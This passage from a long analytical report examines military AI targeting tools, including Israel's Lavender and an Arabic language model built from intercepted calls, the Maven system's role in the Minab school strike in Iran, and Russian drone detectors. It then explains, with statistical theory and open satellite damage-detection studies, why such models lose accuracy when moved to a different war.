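A lower error rate would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. Two officers said that the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a strike on a correctly flagged militant could also kill a family. The army denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a low threshold for identification could make a campaign effectively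 indiscriminate. Accuracy tests need to cover the threshold and the strike rules as well as the model.

### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

In 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, from intercepted Palestinian communications. The evidence that this project exists is better than most of the evidence on Lavender. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had also described it at a conference in Tel Aviv. He said the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever had.

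One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, which the army had obtained partly through surveillance. That is about 11 million hours of speech at 150 words a minute. The unit needed so much because the models then available could handle the standard Arabic of news and official documents but not spoken dialects. Few private phone calls in Palestinian Arabic are available online, but the army had millions.

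Calls with no intelligence value are useful for training language models. A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say they are waiting outside a school. An analyst would ignore the call, but a model can learn from it how people speak. An army that trains language models therefore has a reason to keep the conversations of people it does not suspect. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank in Microsoft's cloud.

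The army wants officers to be able to question the model about particular people. A fluent answer can be wrong, and a false statement that two people met could lead to an arrest. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, acknowledged that such models often give answers that make no sense. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had started using it.

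Smaller models were already in use in the West Bank. Sources said that one flagged people whose words indicated "troublemaking", and that the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. These predictions are very difficult to test, because if soldiers arrest a man over one, nobody learns whether he would have thrown anything. The arrest is also weak evidence that the prediction was right. Several sources said that vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial. If developers used arrest records as labels, the model would be trained to predict whom the army tends to arrest, and its score could improve without it predicting violence any better.

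The army did not answer specific questions about the model. It said only that its use of technological tools follows "a rigorous process led by professionals". It did not deny the project or give any information about the model's accuracy.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

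A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but Maven did not necessarily find them at that speed. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, keeps a list of fixed targets in Iran that intelligence staff have compiled over decades. Much of the first day's work was probably ranking sites from that list and matching them to weapons.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that target reviewers have very little time to confirm that each target is legitimate. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly warned Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. B. described a similar shortage in Gaza, where officers responded by lowering the threshold. There is no public evidence that American commanders did the same.

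### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died, while O'Connor gives 156. An Associated Press investigation, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), found that the school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago.

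It is reasonably clear that the United States carried out the Tomahawk missile strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and a UN fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," but added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

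The dispute is about how the school became a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that human analysts had missed the changes in satellite images and that the compound had probably been on the target list for a long time. His sources thought AI probably would not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

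An analyst noted in 2019 that the building seemed to have changed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a later Los Angeles Times report. But the analyst used an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its record.

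In October Bloomberg added that Maven had used this outdated record and included the site among its recommended targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's findings, which came from people involved in the internal review. These people said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Nobody in these accounts claims that the software ordered or carried out the strike. This is second-hand evidence from anonymous sources, but it fits what other outlets found about the database.

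These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and the site might well have been on the target list even if officers had planned the whole campaign on paper. But Maven could have made the error harder to catch by cutting hours of work on target lists to minutes and by presenting an old record as a new recommendation. Albergotti's sources may be right that software searching the internet would have found the school, but that would not have helped if the software in use relied on the military's own database.

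Human safeguards had also weakened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut an office that worked to prevent civilian harm, which stopped its updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that US forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, said people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the attack. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

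The case matters for any model that uses military records, because retraining the model on the same records cannot correct errors in them. Suppose developers tested Maven by comparing its recommendations with the official target database. The school would count as a correct recommendation, since the database listed it as a military site. Maven could score 100 per cent precision on this test despite the error. To find the error, someone would have to compare the database with an independent source, such as new satellite images or a public map.

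Old records can also look more reliable than they are. If three reports repeat the same years-old entry, a program that counts them as separate sources will treat the site as well confirmed. Developers can reduce this risk by tracing each claim to its original observation and showing the date to the person who approves the target. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a human. That check would probably have flagged Minab, but it would miss a school that was not on the map, such as one that had opened recently.

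The rate of outdated records is unknown, but even a low one matters on this scale. If 1 per cent of entries were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would contain ten mistakes and a list of 13,000 would contain 130. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces cannot know whether AI improves matters unless they assess the effects of their strikes afterwards. A public investigation of Minab would be a good start, but investigating a random sample of the other 13,000 strikes would show much more about how often such errors occur.

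### Russian drones and combat data

Sputnik, the state outlet that reported Russia's sharing of combat data, has an interest in making the programme look impressive. Captured drones provide evidence that does not depend on Moscow. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor on a Chinese-made minicomputer. Ukraine wants tighter export controls, which gives it a motive to publicise such parts, but the parts themselves are fairly solid evidence.

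The V2U's processor is powerful enough to run a detector on board, but that doesn't tell us what data the detector was trained on or how often it picks the right target. Engineers who copied the model from a captured drone could measure its recall and precision by running it on their own labelled images. They might also learn which types of vehicle it distinguishes. They would still have trouble telling whether its training images came from the Russian military, social media or a simulator.

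There is some evidence that Russia shares drone technology and experience with its partners, but much less that it shares training data. Kyrylo Budanov, who then headed Ukrainian military intelligence, said in June 2025 that Russia was helping North Korea start producing Shahed-type drones. In April 2025, Reuters reported, citing US officials, that Chinese officers had been behind Russian lines to learn tactical lessons. The best-known transfer with Iran was to Russia, whose Shahed-type drones began as an Iranian design.

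None of this shows that Moscow has given any of the three countries annotated recordings. Moscow could pass on much of their benefit by supplying a drone with a trained model already installed. The buyer would get the detector, but would have to collect its own data to test it or adapt it to other targets.

### Are occupied populations a weapons laboratory?

The Australian journalist Antony Loewenstein argues in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) that Israel develops and tests weapons and surveillance technology on Palestinians and then sells it around the world. Palestinians cannot refuse to take part, while companies gain experience and can market their products as "combat-proven". The book appeared before the war that began in October 2023, so the reports on Lavender and the language model are new evidence for judging its argument.

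Israel's Unit 8200 used the private conversations of Palestinians under military rule to build a tool that may later help to incriminate them. Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, told +972 Magazine that Palestinians had become "subjects in Israel's laboratory". An Israeli general, Yael Grossman, linked fighting to development at a Tel Aviv University event in February 2024. "Friction creates data," she said, according to +972, and this was helping the army to grow faster.

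The evidence of exports is weaker for these systems. Israel sells drones and surveillance products to many countries, but the investigations describe Lavender and the language model as the army's own tools and do not report a foreign sale of either. Knowledge can still spread, because reservists from technology companies joined Unit 8200 during the war and presumably took what they learned back to their civilian jobs.

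Defenders of Israel can reply that the army built these tools to fight armed groups that had attacked the country, and would have built them without foreign customers. Every army learns from its wars, and manufacturers everywhere advertise how their products were used in combat. Ukraine is opening its battlefield data to foreign companies, and few people accuse it of experimenting on its population. The IDF says its tools make intelligence more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

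This is a good reply to the claim that Israel keeps Palestinians under occupation in order to develop weapons. Later sales do not show why a government fights or occupies territory. The IDF's claim about reducing harm is less persuasive because it includes no comparison of strikes made with and without the tools.

The comparison with Ukraine is a weaker answer to the objection about consent. Ukrainians can vote out a government that misuses recordings of them, at least once wartime restrictions on elections end, but Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote out the government whose army records their calls. The objection would stand even if Israel never exported a system, and it would apply equally to Russia if Russia trained models on communications intercepted in occupied Ukraine.

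The word "laboratory" may also give the sellers too much credit, because a laboratory keeps records of its failures. The closest thing to an experiment in the reports on Gaza is the check of several hundred names, which measured precision once but not recall. A foreign government buying a system with this history would know that an army had used it extensively, but would have little basis for predicting how many mistakes it would make in a different population.

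## What statistics says about moving a model to another war

Whether a model trained on one war will work in another is partly a statistical question, and machine-learning researchers have studied its general form for about twenty years. They have found no way to guarantee a model's error rate in a new setting without labelled data from that setting or assumptions that nobody can check without such data. But they can explain fairly precisely how different changes between settings harm a model's performance, which helps a developer decide what to measure.

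### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for what a detector receives, such as a picture of a vehicle, and Y for the correct label, here "military" or "civilian". P(X) describes how often each kind of picture turns up in a war's footage, and P(Y) how common each label is. P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given the picture, and P(X | Y) describes how vehicles with a given label look. There are two equivalent ways to combine them into a description of all the footage:

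P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

In these terms, distribution shift is a change in P(X, Y), and statisticians sort the cases by which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given an input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Similarly, a tank in fog or in a desert is still a tank, but training data from Ukrainian fields contains few such images.

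In label shift, or prior probability shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. For example, tanks might look the same in the new war but be rarer relative to tractors and lorries.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same picture needs a different label. A pickup truck with several men in the back may belong to a militia in one war and carry farm workers in another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a civilian example in which an article counts as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a model tries to learn.

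A move to another war usually brings all three at once.

### The same detector with fewer targets

Label shift is what lowers a detector's precision on a quieter front, and its effect is the easiest of the three to calculate. The formula needs the detector's recall r, its false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm) and the share q of the examined objects that are targets:

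precision = r × q ÷ (r × q + f × (1 − q))

Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the total number of alarms. Suppose a detector has 70 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and examines 10,000 objects in each of two wars.

| Share of objects that are targets | Targets present | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 89% |
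| 0.5% | 50 | 35 | about 100 | 26% |

The model recognises both targets and harmless objects exactly as well in the second war as in the first, yet about three in four of its alarms are false. To get back to 89 per cent precision, its developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 22, to about 0.045 per cent, without losing recall.

An army can estimate the new share of targets without labelling anything if r and f stay the same. If a is the share of objects that set off an alarm, then q = (a − f) ÷ (r − f). In the second war a is about 1.35 per cent, which gives the correct share of 0.5 per cent. But the detector would raise just as many alarms if there were no targets and unfamiliar rocks had pushed its false-alarm rate up to 1.35 per cent. Someone has to look at what set off the alarms to tell these cases apart.

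### The Ben-David bound

The best-known general result covers all three kinds of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a model's error in a new setting, for models that give a yes-or-no answer such as "target" or "not a target":

ε(new) ≤ ε(old) + ½d + λ

The terms ε(old) and ε(new) are the shares of objects that the model labels wrongly in the old war and the new one. A developer can measure ε(old) on an ordinary test set.

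The term d measures how much the pictures differ between the wars, ignoring their labels. H is the set of all models that training could have produced, for example every possible setting of one neural network's parameters. Any two models in H give different answers on some share of the pictures from the old war and some share of those from the new one. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs, is ½d. If one pair differs on 4 per cent of pictures from Ukraine and on 30 per cent of pictures from a desert, ½d is at least 26 percentage points.

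The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the old and new wars that any single model in H can achieve. If the best model is wrong about 2 per cent of objects in Ukraine and 6 per cent in the desert, λ is 8 percentage points. If pickup trucks are military in one war and civilian in the other, and nothing else in the picture distinguishes them, no model can be right about them in both. If the footage contains many such pickups, λ is large.

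Suppose the detector's old error is 5 per cent and ½d is exactly 26 points. The bound is then 5 + 26 + 8 = 39 per cent. The real error may be far lower, since the theorem gives only an upper limit.

The proof uses the best joint model, h\*. In the new war, the detector can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two give different answers. By the definition of d, they differ on the new pictures at most ½d more often than on the old ones. On the old pictures, they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so they differ at most as often as ε(old) plus the error of h\* on those pictures. The errors of h\* on the old and new pictures add up to λ.

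Even a tight bound of this type could mislead a commander, because it limits the share of all answers that are wrong. In the base-rate example, that share drops from 3.9 per cent in the first war to 1.1 per cent in the second, even though precision falls sharply. A detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong about only 0.5 per cent of objects in the second war.

### Why the bound certifies so little

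Calculating λ requires labelled pictures from the new war. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of them to estimate λ would not need to adapt an old model.

No method can guarantee an accurate model for a new war using only labels from old wars and unlabelled footage from the new one. Two new wars could produce identical drone video even though militiamen drive the pickups in one and farmers drive them in the other. Any such method would produce the same model for both wars, and that model would be wrong about the pickups in at least one.

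Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that learning can fail even when the labelling rule stays the same, unless the old and new pictures are also similar and some single model works well in both settings. They also examined reweighting, in which a developer gives more importance to old pictures that resemble the new ones. Reweighting can greatly improve the result in one task and badly damage it in another, even though the developer cannot tell the two tasks apart.

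The term d causes a different problem, because it can be large for reasons unrelated to targets. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that bounds of this type are useless when models in H can perfectly separate old pictures from new ones. Telling snow from sand is easy, so ½d could reach 1 for a move from a Ukrainian winter to a desert, and the theorem would then allow an error of 100 per cent. A detector that relied only on a vehicle's shape might still work equally well in both places.

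The full theorem also has a fourth term, because developers have to estimate d from samples:

4 × √((2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled pictures from each war and δ is the accepted probability that the samples mislead. The VC dimension, v, measures the models' flexibility as the largest number of pictures to which models in H can assign every possible combination of labels. Suppose v is 1 million, which is modest for an image network, and m is 5 million, the number of annotated frames in Avengers Labs. This term alone is then about 10, an error of 1,000 per cent. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take about 80 billion independent pictures from each war.

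Most later bounds have had similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new setting. They calculated four bounds for networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They arranged the data so that labels kept their meaning and both settings contained the same kinds of image, conditions that a developer moving a model between wars could not count on. All four bounds still exceeded 100 per cent error, though some became informative when they used part of the training data to tighten the calculation.

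Rosenfeld and Garg propose a more practical estimate. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the detector on old footage and contradict it as often as possible on new footage. If the critic rarely contradicts the detector on the new footage, the detector's error has probably not risen much. For models trained in ordinary ways, a version of the resulting bound on error held in about 99 per cent of the shifts they tested. The bound assumes that the detector does no worse against the true labels than against the critic's labels. This is reasonable when weather causes the shift, but much less so when an enemy chooses camouflage to defeat the detector.

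Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this calculation can make a shift look smaller than it is, because the usual way of training the critic can miss the largest disagreement. Their corrected method found more disagreement in almost 80 per cent of the scenarios they tested.

Some newer methods may withhold a certificate when the new data look too different, which would be useful to an armed force. When they certify a model, the usual guarantee still includes λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case (Stavropoulos, 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*). *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) obtains a certificate that a developer can check, by assuming that P(Y | X) stays the same and that the change in the pictures stays within a known limit. For neural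 networks that adapt during use, complete and informative certification "remains open", according to *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026).

None of this is evidence that a particular model will fail in a new war, because a model's real error can be 3 per cent even when the upper bound on that error is 100 per cent.

### What war footage leaves out

Data from the old war usually have selection bias, meaning that some things were more likely to be recorded than others, but the theory treats them as a fair sample of that war. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, and this is true of much of the data in a war. Drone crews film where they expect the enemy, in weather they can fly in, and where jamming doesn't block the video. If an archive only lacks images taken in fog, the labels on its clear pictures can still be right, and the developer at least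 knows what is missing.

Recording only confirmed strikes can do subtler harm, because whether a target enters the archive then depends on the result of the attack. Suppose an area contains 70 exposed tanks and 30 well-hidden ones, and crews confirm hits on 60 of the exposed tanks and 10 of the hidden ones. A detector that finds 90 per cent of exposed tanks and 30 per cent of hidden ones would have a recall of 81 per cent on the archive but only 72 per cent on all the tanks. The archive would therefore overstate the detector's recall even in the war where the data was collected. Ukraine's points scheme, which rewards only verified strikes, could produce such a record.

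The false-alarm rate is hard to measure when the data contain too few civilians. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on a test set of 300 labelled civilian vehicles. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would achieve the same result about one time in 20. In the earlier example, that rate was enough to reduce precision to 26 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.045 per cent, the test would need about 6,600 civilian vehicles and no false alarms.

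Most archives also show the equipment of one enemy. A detector trained only on vehicles used in Ukraine must either miss an unfamiliar Chinese or Iranian vehicle or give it one of its existing labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift does not work in this case. That measure compares a picture's label in the old setting with its label in the new one, but a picture that never occurred in the old setting had no label there. Chen and Xia instead pair new pictures with similar old ones and compare their labels. Developers can estimate this measure, but only with labelled pictures from both wars.

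A test set drawn from the same archive as the training data has the same gaps, so it cannot reveal them. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and its contractors, that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect. They consider vetting especially important for data used in targeting and intelligence.

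### Confidence that stays high when accuracy falls

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each answer. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Developers can achieve this on old data by rescaling the scores, but the detector may not stay calibrated in another war.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 public image collections, including satellite and medical images. They calibrated each model on old data and used its average confidence on new data to predict its accuracy on that data. For models trained in ordinary ways, the prediction was too high in about 88 per cent of the shifts from old to new data, by an average of about 12 percentage points in those cases. The gap grew as accuracy fell. None of the collections was military, but the finding is worrying for any operator who relies on low confidence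 scores as a warning of trouble.

A model can be highly confident in unfamiliar conditions because it learns what separates the classes in its training data, which can be much less than a full description of each class. If a hot engine and a boxy outline were enough to separate tanks from cars, a large generator might get a higher tank score than any real tank. Many models also have no "none of these" option.

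Label shift can ruin calibration by itself. Suppose a calibrated detector gives a blurred shape 90 per cent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, in the war where 10 per cent of objects are targets. In the war where only 0.5 per cent are targets, the odds that any given object is a target are about 22 times lower. The same shape then has odds of about 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29 per cent, but the detector still shows 90 per cent. A developer who knows the new share of targets can correct the score with the same arithmetic, but this does not fix errors caused by unfamiliar scenery or changed meanings.

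### When more data helps

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), a paper on traffic signals, takes an optimistic view of covariate shift, treating it as just a lack of training examples that developers can solve by adding more where possible. This is broadly right if the new examples come from the missing conditions. A detector that fails in snow should improve with ten thousand varied pictures of tanks in snow, but may improve very little with another million from the same summer as its existing training data.

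More footage from the old war improves the picture of that war but doesn't make the new war more similar to it. Ben-David and colleagues calculated how a developer should weight old and new labelled examples to get the lowest bound. The total difference between the settings, A, is made up of ½d, its sampling term and λ. Once the developer has at least v ÷ A² labelled examples from the new setting, the best weighting ignores the old data entirely, however much of it there is. With v at 1,601 and A at 0.715, values chosen to resemble their experiments on product reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 examples.

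That number comes from a loose bound and does not carry over to drone video, but the principle is useful. If A were only 0.1, the threshold would rise to about 160,000 examples, so data from a similar war would stay valuable for much longer.

To correct for label shift, a developer mainly needs to know the new share of targets and adjust the alarm threshold. Under concept shift, adding data from the old war reinforces the old labels. Mixing labelled pickups from both wars does not solve this, because the model would learn only that pickups are sometimes military. The developer needs to give the model other information, such as the location or what the passengers are doing, or train a separate model for each war.

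Collecting more data in the same biased way also does not remove the bias. With ten times as many confirmed strikes, hidden tanks would still make up one in seven tanks in the archive, compared with three in ten on the ground.

Unlabelled footage from the new war is cheaper than labelled footage. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that such data helps in some settings, but that the amount needed can grow without limit even under very strong assumptions. One popular method uses the unlabelled footage to train a network so that its internal representations of pictures from the two wars match. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which the representations match and the model has a low error rate in the old setting but still fails in the new one.

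The most dependable remedy is to label a random sample of footage from the new war and measure the detector's performance directly, which requires no bound. If the sample contains 100 independent targets and the detector finds 70, its recall is 70 per cent, give or take about 9 points. Where only 0.5 per cent of objects are targets, annotators would have to examine about 20,000 objects to find 100. At ten seconds each, this would take about 56 hours, very little compared with building a training archive. But nobody can sample a war that has not started, so a country buying a detector in peacetime has to rely on tests elsewhere and footage from earlier conflicts.

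## Open experiments on accuracy across places and conflicts

Armed forces rarely publish tests of their targeting software, but researchers have openly tested methods for a related task, finding damaged buildings in satellite images of several wars. Analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, compare detailed images from before and after an attack and mark each building that looks damaged. UNOSAT publishes these labels for cities in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Gaza, so researchers can test the same method in different places.

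Nobody has checked most of these labels on the ground, and an analyst viewing an image taken from directly above can miss a hole in a wall. A model's score therefore measures how often it agrees with the UN's analysts, which only approximates how often it is right.

Most of the studies report AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen damaged building higher than a randomly chosen intact one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on how common damage is, so it is convenient for comparing cities, but a method with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms.

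### Familiar cities and new ones

Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning*, trained a neural network on satellite images of six Syrian cities. They cut the images into squares about 32 metres wide and used UNOSAT's labels to mark squares that contained a destroyed building. Each square appears in several images (22 for Aleppo), so the team put all the images of a square into either the training set or the test set to avoid testing the network on squares used in training. A second model then adjusted the network's scores using neighbouring squares and earlier and later images. The combined system had an AUC of 0.91 overall and at least 0.80 in every city.

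All six cities had supplied training data, though, so this result does not show how well the method would work in a seventh. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024) also reports results for a version trained on Aleppo alone. The AUC for Raqqa fell from 0.87 to 0.58, and the average for the other Syrian cities fell to 0.7. The scores fell because the excluded data came from the cities in the test. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because Aleppo had supplied 72 per cent of all the labelled squares.

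The loss was smaller in a Ukrainian experiment with a much simpler model. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, combined three measures of change for 75,825 buildings in seven cities. When they trained and tested the model on different buildings in the same city, its average AUC was 0.686. When they tested it on each city in turn after training it on the other six, the average fell to 0.614. The model thus lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing, even within one country and one year of war. A fixed formula that combined two of the measures, using the same weights in every city, scored 0.676, better than the trained model did in unfamiliar cities. The formula's score is probably slightly too high, because the team chose it after comparing several formulas on these same cities.

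Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, began with a model trained on synthetic images and images of natural disasters. They measured its performance by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Their overall score combines the F1 for four grades of damage so that one badly recognised grade can lower the total. On held-out images of the same disasters, the model scored 0.76.

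The team then labelled 5,075 buildings in six Ukrainian areas. For each area, they tested the original model there, trained it further on the other five areas and tested it again. In a separate experiment, they trained it on half of an area and tested it on the other half.

| Area tested | No Ukrainian training | Trained on the other five areas | Trained on half of the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
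| Bakhmut | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Hostomel-Irpin | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Lysychansk | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mariupol | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Rubizhne | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Ukrainian examples improved the model's score everywhere, but it never came close to 0.76. The score improved least in Hostomel-Irpin, where the model kept confusing major damage with complete destruction. The team attributes this to a cluster of small industrial buildings with metal roofs, which looked very different from those in the training data.

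As training data, a few hundred buildings from the area itself were on average slightly more useful than about 4,000 from elsewhere in Ukraine. This comparison is rough, because the models in the last column were tested on only half of each area. Risso, Goffi and colleagues also found local data valuable in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024). They divided Mariupol into quarters, trained on three and tested on the fourth. Their best model's F1 for three grades of damage was 59 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the same type of model trained only on natural disasters. Their largest model did not improve, probably because it memorised the small training set.

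Before it was trained on any Ukrainian data, the model that Gapp and colleagues used was much better at finding buildings in Ukraine than at grading the damage to them. A vehicle detector might likewise still find vehicles in a new war but confuse their types. In that case, a single accuracy figure would not show the errors that matter most for targeting.

### Radar methods that need no training

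Ballinger's own method uses no labels to learn what damage looks like. It relies on free images from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1, which can see through cloud. For each 10-metre pixel, it compares the average strength of the radar echo in the year before the fighting with the average over two months afterwards:

t = |average after − average before| ÷ √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how much the echo varies from image to image in each period, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images in each period. A large t suggests an abrupt change on the ground. The echo from a railway station changes all the time, so a change there must be larger to stand out than one at a quiet house. Ballinger tested the method on 633,199 buildings in 12 cities.

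| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Ukrainian cities | 1–34% | 0.72–0.88 | 25–66% |
| Gaza | 34% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Raqqa, Syria | 45% | 0.77 | 64% |
| Mosul, Iraq | 12% | 0.76 | 39% |
| Aleppo, Syria | 31% | 0.70 | 48% |

The AUC varied about as much within Ukraine as between wars. Only Aleppo's score fell outside the Ukrainian range, and Ballinger attributes the lower Syrian and Iraqi scores to fighting that had already begun during the "before" period. These results are the most encouraging public evidence that one method can work in several wars.

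Ballinger also reports an AUC of 0.88 for Ukraine as a whole, but the scores for the eight Ukrainian cities average 0.80, almost the same as Gaza's 0.81. The pooled figure is probably higher because it also reflects how well the method tells heavily damaged Mariupol from mostly intact Kharkiv, which is easier than picking out the damaged buildings within either city.

Precision was much less stable. In Kharkiv, where the fighting had damaged fewer than 1 per cent of buildings, only a quarter of the method's alarms were correct, although its AUC there was 0.82. In newer results on the method's software page, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, Kremenchuk has the highest AUC of 23 cities, 0.93, but both precision and recall there are below 3 per cent. About 30 of the city's 27,497 buildings were damaged.

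Even these precision figures are optimistic, because Ballinger used each city's labels to choose its alarm threshold. Someone using the method in a new war would have to set the threshold without them. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, tested how much this matters with another radar method that needs no training. They set the threshold on the 2020 harbour explosion in Beirut and then used it in Mariupol. The method found 43 per cent of the destroyed buildings in their Mariupol sample, against 62 per cent when they chose the threshold there. Its precision was higher with the Beirut threshold, at 80 per cent against 69.

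The method's AUC was nearly perfect in both cities, so it still ranked buildings well in Mariupol, but the threshold did not transfer. The sample had only 93 destroyed buildings, but the result fits the team's results using Mariupol's threshold in Gaza. In late November 2023, they estimated that 4.3 per cent of buildings were destroyed, close to UNOSAT's 4.4 per cent. Four months later, their estimate was 10.7 per cent, while UNOSAT's was 15.4 per cent. A buyer who had checked the system only in November would have missed the problem with the threshold.

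### Why the same method gets three different scores

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same method in the same country. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on radar images and UNOSAT labels and tested in Ukrainian locations excluded from training. The model had an AUC of 0.81, and Ballinger's method scored 0.76 on the same test. Ślesiński and colleagues wrote their own version of Ballinger's method and got an average of 0.66. Their version scored 0.68 in Irpin, where Ballinger had reported 0.87.

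Ślesiński and colleagues noticed that their version seemed weaker than the published one but did not find out why. The difference between Ballinger and Dietrich has more to do with how they chose intact buildings. Ballinger compared damaged buildings with undamaged ones in the same city during the war. Dietrich and colleagues compared damaged locations with the same locations in 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

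Their choice makes it almost certain that the building was intact in 2021, but it leaves out intact houses next to ruins, which are a common source of false alarms. In Ballinger's test, 27 per cent of the false alarms were within 10 metres of a damaged building. Rubble, fires and the coarse radar images may all contribute, and some of these alarms may be real damage that the UN's analysts missed.

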